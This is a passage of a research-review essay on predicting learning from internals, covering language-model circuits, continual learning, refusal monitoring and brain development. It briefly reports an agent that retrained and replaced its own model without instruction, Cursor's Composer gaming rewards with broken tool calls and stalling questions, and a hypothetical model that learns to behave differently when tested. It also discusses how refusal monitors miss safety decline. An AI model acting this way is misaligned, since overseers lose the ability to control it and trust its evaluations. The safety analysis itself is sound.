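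For each task, they fitted only α, β and γ, using some of the checkpoints from 11 training runs. The formula then predicted the network's outputs at other checkpoints and for other numbers of tasks. In linear regression, it explained 97 per cent of the variance on average. It also predicts when the network will switch to memorising. If α is 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio of extra complexity to loss advantage quadruples the time before the switch. The observed switching times matched the predictions well, except for the last two.

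This is a strong result for a method that ignores the internals. But the researchers had to know both strategies in advance, and β changes with the network's width. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internals on a related task, in which the training sequences come from K random processes. They found four strategies, each with its own circuit. When K is moderate, a circuit that generalises forms first and later gives way to one that memorises. As K approaches a threshold from below, the generalising phase lasts about four times as long each time the gap halves. Above the threshold, generalisation seems to last indefinitely.

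Gibson and colleagues suggest that the threshold is where the memorising circuit can no longer reliably store and retrieve so many processes. They use a simplified version of the circuit to study how the threshold depends on the network's capacity. Wurgaft's formula can't predict this dependence without new runs, because its β is fitted.

### Representations that change within a long prompt

In a long prompt, a model may also reorganise how it represents familiar words. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed ordinary words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid, then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by moving from neighbour to neighbour. The model never saw the grid, but after enough words, its representations of the words were arranged like the grid. When they placed the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order, the normal weekly ring remained in the two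 strongest directions of the model's activity, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two.

To measure this, they added up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words. The total reached its minimum shortly before the model began to improve rapidly at naming a valid next word. The turning point came later for larger grids and followed a power law, so one could fit the law on small grids and use it to predict the turning point for a larger one.

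However, the model may not use its internal grid to solve the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, an ICLR blog post, points out that induction heads can find a valid next word just by copying what followed the current word earlier. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid visible. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy to 0.30 and disrupted the grid. Removing 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. Previous-token heads mix each word's representation with a neighbour's, and one round of this mixing turned random vectors into a grid.

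A by-product can still be a useful early sign, but strengthening it wouldn't improve the model. The explanation is also incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt and the grid appears only late. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two different graphs and found that the model represented both at once, in separate directions. Replacing late-layer activity transferred the preference for one graph almost completely. They think the model both infers structure and copies. According to *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models often can't use such a representation for another task, so a model that contains the grid may still be unable to answer other questions about it.

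### What is known about larger models

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) probably gives the most detailed account of how language models learn from a prompt. It covers three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Each prompt listed sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after complaints, and the model had to label a new sentence. Attention heads in the middle layers store each sentence's class at its label. Later, about ninety heads find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them.

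The amount of attention that each of these later heads pays to matching labels follows a formula:

share of attention on matching labels = n·s / (n·s + (N − n) + c)

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt, n is the number that match, and s and c are constants for each head. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on prompts with twelve examples and two to six matching labels. For prompts with one matching label, the typical error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama, on a scale from 0 to 1.

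They then tried prompts with eighteen examples, having decided in advance that the typical error should be below 0.07. It was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. Each head has a roughly fixed amount of attention to divide among the matching labels, whereas the formula implies that the total grows as labels are added. One head gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. So a forecast failed when the prompt became 50 per cent longer, even though the circuit had been traced in this detail.

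The circuit does help explain what prompts can't teach. The models never learned to sort words by properties such as their third letter, however many examples the prompt contained. Gao and Gao could not find these properties as directions in the activity at the point where the model answers. When they wrote the missing class information into the labels by hand, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The later part of the circuit was working but had lacked this information. This suggests a possible forecast, that adding more examples probably won't help if a property has no such direction.

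There may also be signs of an ability inside a model before it appears in the model's behaviour. Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, found a three-stage circuit for applying abstract rules that already worked when the prompt had too few examples for high accuracy. With only one example in the prompt, copying in activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) describes a different process in Gemma-2 2B, in which lower layers build up representations of the individual examples and higher layers combine them to identify the task. These models are far smaller than the largest ones in use, and the tasks are simple. Nobody can yet use a large model's weights to list what it could learn from prompts.

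### Notes that a system writes for itself

What a model learns from a prompt normally disappears when the conversation ends, but some systems keep notes. Chan's slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (February 2026) give the agent Moltbot as an example of a system that can rewrite its text memory. Chan considers this a partial form of continual learning because such memory is much less rich than the brain's. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the university AI governance group Oxford AIGI, stresses that the weights don't change when a system learns this way. If a stored document causes harm, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

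Still, the system's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. Its answer depends on its weights, the request and its notes, and its new notes depend on the answer and on what happened next. Someone who completely understood the weights would know how the system uses and writes notes, but not what the notes will contain.

Suppose an agent can do a job by method A or method B. It starts with one note about each. For each job, it picks a method with probability equal to that method's share of the notes, then adds a note about the method it used. After ten jobs, it is equally likely to have added any number of notes about A from zero to ten. In the long run, A's share settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who knew this rule could predict that the agent will settle into a stable mix of the two methods, but not which mix. Someone who read the notes after 100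 jobs could usually predict A's final share to within 10 percentage points.

For systems like this, reading the notes seems better than examining the weights, and it takes much less work. But the notes become part of the prompt, so the prompt gets longer as the file grows, and Gao and Gao's attention formula failed on longer prompts. A safety test with a short file may therefore not predict behaviour with a long one well. Hardly any research seems to measure how well anyone can forecast such systems.

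### Models that change after release

In January 2026, Oxford AIGI wrote that deployed language models such as Claude did not learn from their conversations with users, and that continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models. Some narrower products are close to continual learning. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' interactions and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. For its Tab model, which suggests code, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The weights stay fixed between releases, so this is rapid retraining rather than learning during a conversation. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that the company tests each checkpoint before releasing it, but at this pace any safety assessment has to finish within hours.

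Outside language models, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes commercial software for industrial image recognition that uses continual learning to adapt as production conditions change.

In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered future copies of itself, although nobody had told it to. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights edited itself without any training. According to Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026), the model found an internal direction that separated its finished answers to maths problems from those that ran out of tokens, then weakened that direction in its weights. In a test fixed in advance, its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage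 points. The finding about its internals correctly indicated which change would help, but the model could also run itself during the editing session, so it didn't have to rely on that finding alone.

### How long does a safety assessment last?

Oxford AIGI argues that continual learning undermines the usual way of assessing models. At present a developer gives a model to a safety institute, which tests it and writes a report, and people then use the same model. If the weights change during use, people are no longer using the model that the report describes.

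The post describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. It could change in several ways during that time without anyone attacking it. Conversations with security researchers may teach it more about attacking software. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate reason, so CodeBot may learn to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

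The scenarios are invented, but the worry is reasonable. Chan cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training. How quickly an assessment becomes outdated probably depends on the size and content of the updates. Five hours of small updates may change little, and a developer who keeps old checkpoints can go back to one, though this discards everything the model has learned since.

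Chan argues that current evaluations are too expensive to keep rerunning as a model learns, and that the model may adapt to tests it sees repeatedly, especially if they become part of its training signal. Oxford AIGI proposes checking the model's mechanisms instead. If researchers knew, say, the 50 features that implement refusal, they could check after every update whether those features were still there. This should be cheaper than testing a huge range of prompts, and it might detect damage before the model's behaviour changes. Oxford AIGI acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist yet.

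### Checking whether a mechanism survives

By September 2026 some of the tools had begun to appear. *SafeTune* (2026) is a software library for locating refusal directions and safety circuits in any checkpoint. But the presence or absence of a mechanism is hard to interpret. The name-mover head described earlier lost its function without harming the model's performance, so a monitor that tracked only that head would have raised a false alarm.

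The opposite error is more dangerous. *RefusalGuard* (2026) studies several ways fine-tuning could weaken refusal. The activity that harmful requests produce may no longer fall in the region that leads to refusal, or the region itself may change. The activity may also end up near the region's edge, where a small disturbance can push it out. A small example shows why a monitor has to distinguish a change in the requests' activity from a change in the region. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activity along a refusal direction is above 1.5. The direction is (1, 0), and a harmful request produces the activity (2, 1), which gives a reading of 2.

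- After one fine-tuning run, the direction is the same but the request produces (0.5, 2). The reading is 0.5 and the model complies, although its refusal mechanism is intact.
- After another run, the direction has turned to (0.6, 0.8) and the request produces (1.2, 1.6). The reading is still 2 and the model refuses, but a monitor using the old direction would read 1.2 and report a failure.

*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked refusal directions in three language models during ten training passes over a mixture of logic problems and ordinary dialogue. The directions drifted throughout training, most strongly early on, such as during the first pass. The paper suggests that this drift may be one cause of weaker safety. Because drift occurred in every model, its presence alone would be a poor warning sign. The amount of drift might be more informative, if someone fixed a threshold in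 advance and tested it on new runs.

Monitoring can also miss a decline in safety if it tracks the wrong direction in the weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and measured how far the weights moved along one "safety" direction and two "danger" directions. Movement along the danger directions, which the paper links to declining safety, grew steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero.

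A better check would find the refusal direction again at each checkpoint, measure how strongly harmful requests activate it, and use ablation to test whether refusal still depends on it. This requires running a varied set of harmful requests and examining the model's answers, so much of the check is still behavioural testing. The refusal rate alone isn't enough because, as *SafeTune* notes, it doesn't distinguish a model that refuses harmful requests from one that refuses indiscriminately.

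A monitor may also become less reliable once developers act on its results. If they reject every update that weakens a known refusal feature, the updates they accept may weaken refusal in some other way. Similarly, misalignment in BLOCK-EM eventually returned, apparently by other routes.

### Why the internals are not enough

Even a perfect monitor would describe only the present model. The first section's formula for the effect of a training step requires both the current weights and the gradient on the next data. When a model learns from its users, those data don't exist yet, and they depend partly on what the model does.

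One new version of Cursor's Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous version, and users accepted a larger share of them. Users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never see, so the change in behaviour also changed what the next version could learn from. Chan calls this effect auto-induced distribution shift. Two copies of CodeBot with identical weights could likewise diverge if one were deployed at a security company, where most objections to refusals are legitimate, and the other at a school.

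What a model learns also depends on the reward. According to daily.dev, Cursor's Composer learned in production to make broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A complete map of its circuits beforehand might have shown that it could do these things, but not that doing them would raise its reward, which depended on how Cursor turned users' reactions into rewards.

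In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own data, but developers usually control the problems and the reward, so they can do a pilot run. A pilot run is harder when the model learns from users. Cursor trains on real interactions because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. A developer can release an update to a small group first, but that group may not react as everyone else does, and its members may change how they use the model as it changes. Knowledge of the model's internals can support at most a conditional forecast here, for example that refusals will weaken if users keep rewarding the model for complying.

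## Brain wiring as a predictor of later skills

Like the deployed systems in the previous section, brains keep learning from experience that nobody can fully foresee. They are harder to forecast in one respect, because researchers can't copy a brain and train the copy to see what happens. Instead, researchers have to measure a brain, wait for it to learn, and then check what the measurement could have predicted.

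### Where a reading area will form

People who can read have a small patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, called the visual word form area, that responds more strongly to written words than to faces or objects. Its position varies slightly from person to person. One team tested whether a child's brain wiring before learning to read could predict where the area would later form.

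The researchers scanned 14 children at about age five, when none could read more than a handful of short words, and again at about eight. At five, the place where the word area later formed responded no more strongly to letters than to faces or made-up letters, so activity at that age did not predict where the area would be. The scans were sensitive enough to detect a preference for letters, because eight other children who could already read at five did show one.

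The connections did. Eleven of the children also had usable diffusion scans, which trace bundles of nerve fibres from the way water moves along them. For each small cube of tissue in the region, the researchers estimated how strongly it was connected to every other part of the brain at age five. They fitted a model that related these connections to the response to words at eight in ten children, then used it to predict the map of the eleventh. They did this for each child in turn:

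| Basis of the prediction | Match with the child's actual map at eight |
|---|---|
| The child's own connections at five | 0.47 |
| The average map of the other children at eight | 0.26 |
| Half of the child's own scans at eight | 0.69 |

The numbers are correlations rescaled with Fisher's z, where 0.47 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44. The second row is the important comparison because the area is in roughly the same place in everyone, so any method that predicts the usual place will do fairly well. Predictions from the connections did better than that, so the connections contained information about the individual child. The last row shows roughly the best any method could do with scans this noisy.

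This predicts which components will be used for a skill, not how well a child will read. It was more accurate than a prediction based on present activity, but with only 11 children, the size of the advantage is uncertain. Nobody changed the connections to see whether the area's location would change.

It is also unclear which connections matter. In *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, Li, Osher and colleagues (2020) measured functional connectivity in babies scanned within a week of birth. Functional connectivity is how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together at rest. The future word area was already more strongly connected to language regions than neighbouring visual areas were.

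However, the word area's distinctive link with Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, may partly be a result of learning to read. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* found that this link emerged only at six, when reading lessons usually begin, and then strengthened until at least age 20. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill*, which studied children in their first months of school, didn't find the expected frontal link. Links with language areas in the temporal lobe are better candidates for an early sign, since their strength did not change with age in the first of these two studies. In the 11 children, the left middle temporal gyrus was also the only region to which the future word area was more strongly connected than either of its neighbours.

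### How much a child will gain from tutoring

In *Neural predictors of individual differences in response to math tutoring*, Supekar, Swigart and colleagues (2013) tried to predict how much children would learn. They scanned 24 children aged eight and nine, then gave them eight weeks of one-to-one arithmetic tutoring. According to Digitale (2013), who described the study for Stanford, a combined measure of speed and accuracy improved by 67 per cent on average, but individual gains ranged from 8 to 198 per cent. Sixteen children who had no tutoring did not improve.

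Children with a larger hippocampus, a structure important for memory, tended to gain more from the tutoring. So did children whose hippocampus had stronger functional connections with parts of the prefrontal cortex and with the basal ganglia. IQ, working memory and earlier mathematical ability did not predict the gains. A role for the hippocampus makes sense because the children moved from counting out answers to remembering them during the tutoring.

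If this result holds up, it is a clear case of internal measures predicting learning better than behavioural tests. But with 24 children, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If IQ had a true correlation of 0.3 with the gains, a study of this size would fail to detect it about 70 per cent of the time. The study is therefore only weak evidence that behavioural measures don't predict the gains.

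The brain measures have the opposite problem because a scan provides so many of them. If someone tests 100 measures that have nothing to do with learning, about five will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Researchers can demand stronger evidence, but the measures that pass will still tend to look more predictive than they are.

In a larger study from the same laboratory, *Foundational Number Sense Training Gains Are Predicted by Hippocampal–Parietal Circuits* (2022), Chang, Chen and colleagues spent four weeks teaching children aged seven to ten to compare quantities. They had usable data from 52 children. Children improved more if their hippocampus had a stronger functional connection with the left intraparietal sulcus, a region that helps to represent quantities. The correlation was 0.42 for the left hippocampus, and fell to 0.33 when the researchers fitted the relationship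 on three quarters of the children and used it to predict improvement in the rest.

Even the correlation of 0.33 may be too high, because they chose the exact region using data from all the trained children, including those whose gains they then predicted. To avoid this problem, they also tested a region defined from other published studies. The correlations were 0.35 for the left hippocampus and 0.30 for the right, which corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in gains. The correlation was not significant among 17 untrained children, which suggests that the connection predicts the response to training rather than ordinary improvement.

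Both studies implicate the hippocampus, but they differ on which of its connections matter. Both could be right, since the children were learning different things, but we would also expect the connections to differ if some were chance findings. At this level of accuracy, a scan does little to help decide whether a particular child should have tutoring.

### What a monkey can learn in a day

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) chose what their animals had to learn. This makes their prediction much easier to test than those in the studies of children, where the researchers could only observe who learned what.

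Two monkeys moved a cursor on a screen using only the activity of 85 to 91 neural units (signals from single electrodes) in the motor cortex. A computer converted this activity into the cursor's speed and direction by a fixed rule, or mapping. When the researchers changed the mapping, the monkeys had to relearn how to control the cursor.

The forecast rests on the fact that neurons in a network don't vary independently. Suppose there are only three neurons, and the first two always fire at the same rate. Every pattern the network produces then has the form (u, u, v). These patterns fill a flat plane within the three-dimensional space of all conceivable patterns. Neuroscientists call such a surface the network's neural manifold. Now consider two new mappings:

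- The cursor's speed is the first neuron's rate minus the third's. The monkey can produce any speed with patterns it already has, and only needs to learn which pattern now produces which speed.
- The cursor's speed is the first neuron's rate minus the second's. Every existing pattern gives a speed of zero. To move the cursor, the monkey has to make the first two neurons fire at different rates, which they never do at present.

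In the real experiment, the manifold had about ten dimensions. At the start of each day, Sadtler and colleagues measured it and gave the monkey a mapping that was easy to use. They then switched to a new mapping that depended on patterns either within the manifold (42 sessions) or outside it (54 sessions). The monkeys regained good control with the mappings inside the manifold, but control generally remained poor with those outside it. When the researchers restored the original mapping, the monkeys briefly did worse only after using a mapping inside the manifold, which is another sign that they had learned only those mappings.

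The researchers chose the two kinds of mapping to impair control equally at first, so the mappings outside the manifold were not simply harder from the start. Unlike in the example with three neurons, they still let the monkey move the cursor a little. The researchers also matched how far the new mappings were from the old one and how much individual neurons would have to change.

This is one of the best forecasts from internals among the cases so far. The researchers measured the manifold before the learning began and had a definite prediction. They could not have worked out which mappings the monkey would learn from its performance just after the switch. They could have found out by letting it practise, but only for one mapping at a time, whereas they could use the manifold to predict the result for every possible mapping. The result resembles the finding that language models generalise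 better from facts that a linear probe can already read before fine-tuning. However, only two monkeys took part, and the same test has not been done for skills such as reading, where nobody knows the mapping from activity to behaviour.

Golub, Sadtler, Oby and colleagues (2018) later found that during this kind of short-term learning, the monkeys kept using a fixed repertoire of neural activity patterns and associated them with different movements, even though this was not the best way to control the cursor. A forecaster can therefore predict whether a monkey will learn and roughly how good its control will get.

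Oby and colleagues (2019) gave monkeys several days to practise with mappings outside the manifold. Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* reports that new patterns of activity then emerged, and that the researchers established that these patterns caused the new ability. The manifold measured on the first morning therefore predicts only what a monkey can learn within hours. Predicting slower learning would require knowing how the manifold itself changes.

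### Which neurons will store a memory

Researchers can also make predictions about single neurons. If a mouse hears a tone just before an electric shock, it learns to fear the tone, and a non-random subset of neurons in a brain region called the lateral amygdala stores the memory.

Han and colleagues (2007) used a virus to raise the level of CREB, a protein that helps to switch genes on, in some of a mouse's neurons before it learned. According to the review *Writing the Engram*, those neurons were more likely to become part of the memory. Later experiments by Zhou, Yiu and their colleagues suggested that this was because the neurons were more excitable, meaning they needed less input to fire. The review describes a competition to join the memory, which the more excitable neurons win. Conversely, neurons with reduced CREB function seem to be excluded from the memory, as Sargin, Mercaldo and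 colleagues (2013) note in *CREB regulates spine density of lateral amygdala neurons*.

The chosen neurons matter for recall. *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace* describes how Zhou and colleagues temporarily silenced the neurons that had extra CREB during a memory test. The animals then remembered the tone much less well, and the effect was reversible.

CREB has many effects, so excitability may not be the whole explanation. Sargin and colleagues studied how CREB affects dendritic spines, the small protrusions where neurons receive many of their connections. A neuron with more spines might join a memory because it gets more input. Rogerson, Jayaprakash and colleagues (2016), in *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms for Trapping and Activating Emotional Memories*, used light to control neurons in the same region and concluded that both CREB and excitability influence which neurons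 store a fear memory.

These experiments show that a neuron's state before learning affects its later role. But most of them changed the neurons first, and natural differences between neurons may be smaller than the ones the experiments created and may vary from hour to hour. A stricter test would measure excitability in many untouched neurons and predict which would join the next memory. Even a perfect prediction would not reveal the memory's content, which depends on what happens to the mouse.

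### The same tissue with different input

Experiments on newborn ferrets show that a brain region's function depends on its input, so one cannot forecast what the region will do from its tissue alone. Sur and colleagues damaged a brain structure that normally receives signals from the eyes and cut the pathway that brings sound to the auditory thalamus, a relay station on the way to the cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* explains that nerve fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

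Neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to visual stimuli. According to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex*, they even developed preferences for edges at a particular angle and movement in a particular direction, which are typical of the visual cortex. A forecast based only on the tissue of the auditory cortex at birth would have been wrong. Knowing where its input would come from could have improved the forecast. This fits the finding that connections predict the position of the word area.

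The tissue still limited the changes somewhat. The cells of the rewired thalamus kept their normal auditory arrangement, although the fibres from the eyes formed groups much like those in the visual thalamus.

It is also debatable how completely the cortex changed its function. Rewired ferrets learned to tell lights from sounds. They could still recognise a light as visual after researchers destroyed the normal visual relay, but lost this ability when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. *Against cortical reorganisation* accepts that the rewired cortex was responsible for the ability, but points out that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which didn't require the preference for angles that the neurons had developed. The auditory cortex may always have performed a general kind of signal processing, which it now applied to signals from the eyes. If so, a forecast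 based on the tissue would have been right about the kind of computation but wrong about its use.

### Periods when experience has lasting effects

The ferret experiments used newborn animals, and timing matters a great deal in development. A critical period is a stretch early in life when a temporary problem with the senses can have permanent effects. In the classic example, an animal that has one eye closed for a while when young sees poorly with that eye for life. The same closure in an adult does far less harm.

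Artificial networks have similar critical periods. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Achille and colleagues trained image classifiers first on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the networks never reached normal accuracy, no matter how long they then trained on sharp pictures. Turning the pictures upside down during the early period did no lasting damage.

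The effect doesn't require complicated neurons. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found it in the kind of network whose learning can be calculated exactly, and linked it to competition between sources of input. A small example shows how such competition can work. Suppose two eyes see the same thing, and the network should reproduce it. Eye 1 has connection strength a, and eye 2 has strength b. Each strength is a product of two equal weights, as in the earlier section on linear networks, so

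τ da/dt = 2a(1 − a − b) and τ db/dt = 2b(1 − a − b)

Both strengths start at 0.001. While eye 2 is covered, b stays at 0.001 and a grows alone. Once both eyes are open, a and b grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between them never changes again. Learning stops when they add up to 1:

| Time eye 2 is covered | a when the cover comes off | Final b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
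| 0.5τ | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| 1τ | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| 2τ | 0.052 | 0.02 |

After 1τ, the network's output is still less than 1 per cent of what it should be, so a behavioural test would show almost no change. But eye 2 has already lost about three quarters of its final strength. The finished network makes no errors with both eyes open, so more training doesn't repair the damage, which shows up only when someone covers eye 1. The two eyes' strengths when the cover comes off are enough to predict all of this.

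It is harder to tell when a critical period begins or ends in larger networks. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that Achille and colleagues found critical periods early in training but could not identify the exact epoch, and that later work offered no systematic way to identify it. The paper proposes a method for finding these periods during training. Without such a method, a forecaster can know a network's internals and the data it will train on and still misjudge how much that data will change it.

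### Eight worms with the same genes

The worm *C. elegans* shows how much of brain development repeats from one animal to the next. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2021) mapped every synapse (a contact through which one cell signals to another) in the brains of eight worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. This kind of map is called a connectome. The worms were genetically identical and grew up in the same standard conditions, so they are a little like language models trained from different random seeds. Mapping a brain requires slicing it up, so each worm could be mapped at only one age.

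The brain's overall shape was largely in place at birth. The number of synapses then rose from about 1,300 to about 8,000, and the number of connections (pairs of cells joined by at least one synapse) grew 2.4-fold from about 800. By comparing the worms, Witvliet and colleagues sorted the connections into three kinds:

| Kind of connection | Change with age | Share of adult connections | Share of adult synapses |
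|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Keeps its relative strength from birth | 43% | 72% |
| Developmentally dynamic | Strengthens or weakens in the same way in every worm | 14% | about 12% |
| Variable | No consistent pattern, and missing in some worms | 43% | 16% |

Someone with a wiring map of a newborn worm could therefore predict quite a lot about how its wiring will develop. Connections among interneurons, which lie between the senses and the muscles and may form the worm's decision-making core, mostly stay the same. Cells that already have many connections gain a disproportionate share of new inputs. New connections usually form where two cells already touch at birth, and are more likely where the contact is larger. The correlation between contact size and the chance of a new connection was 0.87, but this applies to groups of cell pairs, and predicting which particular pair will connect would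 be much harder.

The variable connections limit such forecasts. Most contain only one or two synapses, so they may matter less than their number suggests. But neither the genes nor the standard conditions determine them, so the remaining explanations are chance and small differences in each worm's experience. The exact shares are also uncertain because the study mapped so few worms, only two of them adults. It mapped no worm twice, so it can show what usually changes but can't test a forecast for an individual.

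### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a complete connectome shows only which cells are connected and by how many synapses. It doesn't show how excitable each neuron is, although excitability helps determine which neurons store a memory. It also leaves out much of the influence of modulatory neurons, because the chemicals they release spread through the surrounding tissue instead of acting only at synapses.

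For forecasting, the most important thing a wiring diagram omits is the rule by which synapses change. Suppose neurons A and B each have three synapses onto neuron C, and A usually fires just before C while B usually fires just after it. If synapses strengthen when the sending cell fires first and weaken when it fires second, A will come to influence C more than B does. If the rule is reversed, B will have more influence, even though the initial wiring diagram is the same. The developers of an artificial network know its rule exactly because they chose it, but neuroscientists have to work out the brain's rule by experiment, and it may differ between types of cell.

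The monkeys may fail to produce new patterns outside the manifold partly because they lack useful feedback about how to correct their activity there, and not only because of their existing connections. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* reproduced the monkeys' difficulty in a simulated network that adjusted its connections using a feedback signal it first had to learn.

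A simulation can produce the same result as the monkey experiments without matching them in every respect. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, changes outside the manifold disrupted a trained network's reaching movements, while changes within it did not. In the monkeys, both kinds of change disrupted control at first and differed only in the later learning. A model has to reproduce that learning before anyone can use it to forecast what a monkey will be able to do after a day or a week of practice.
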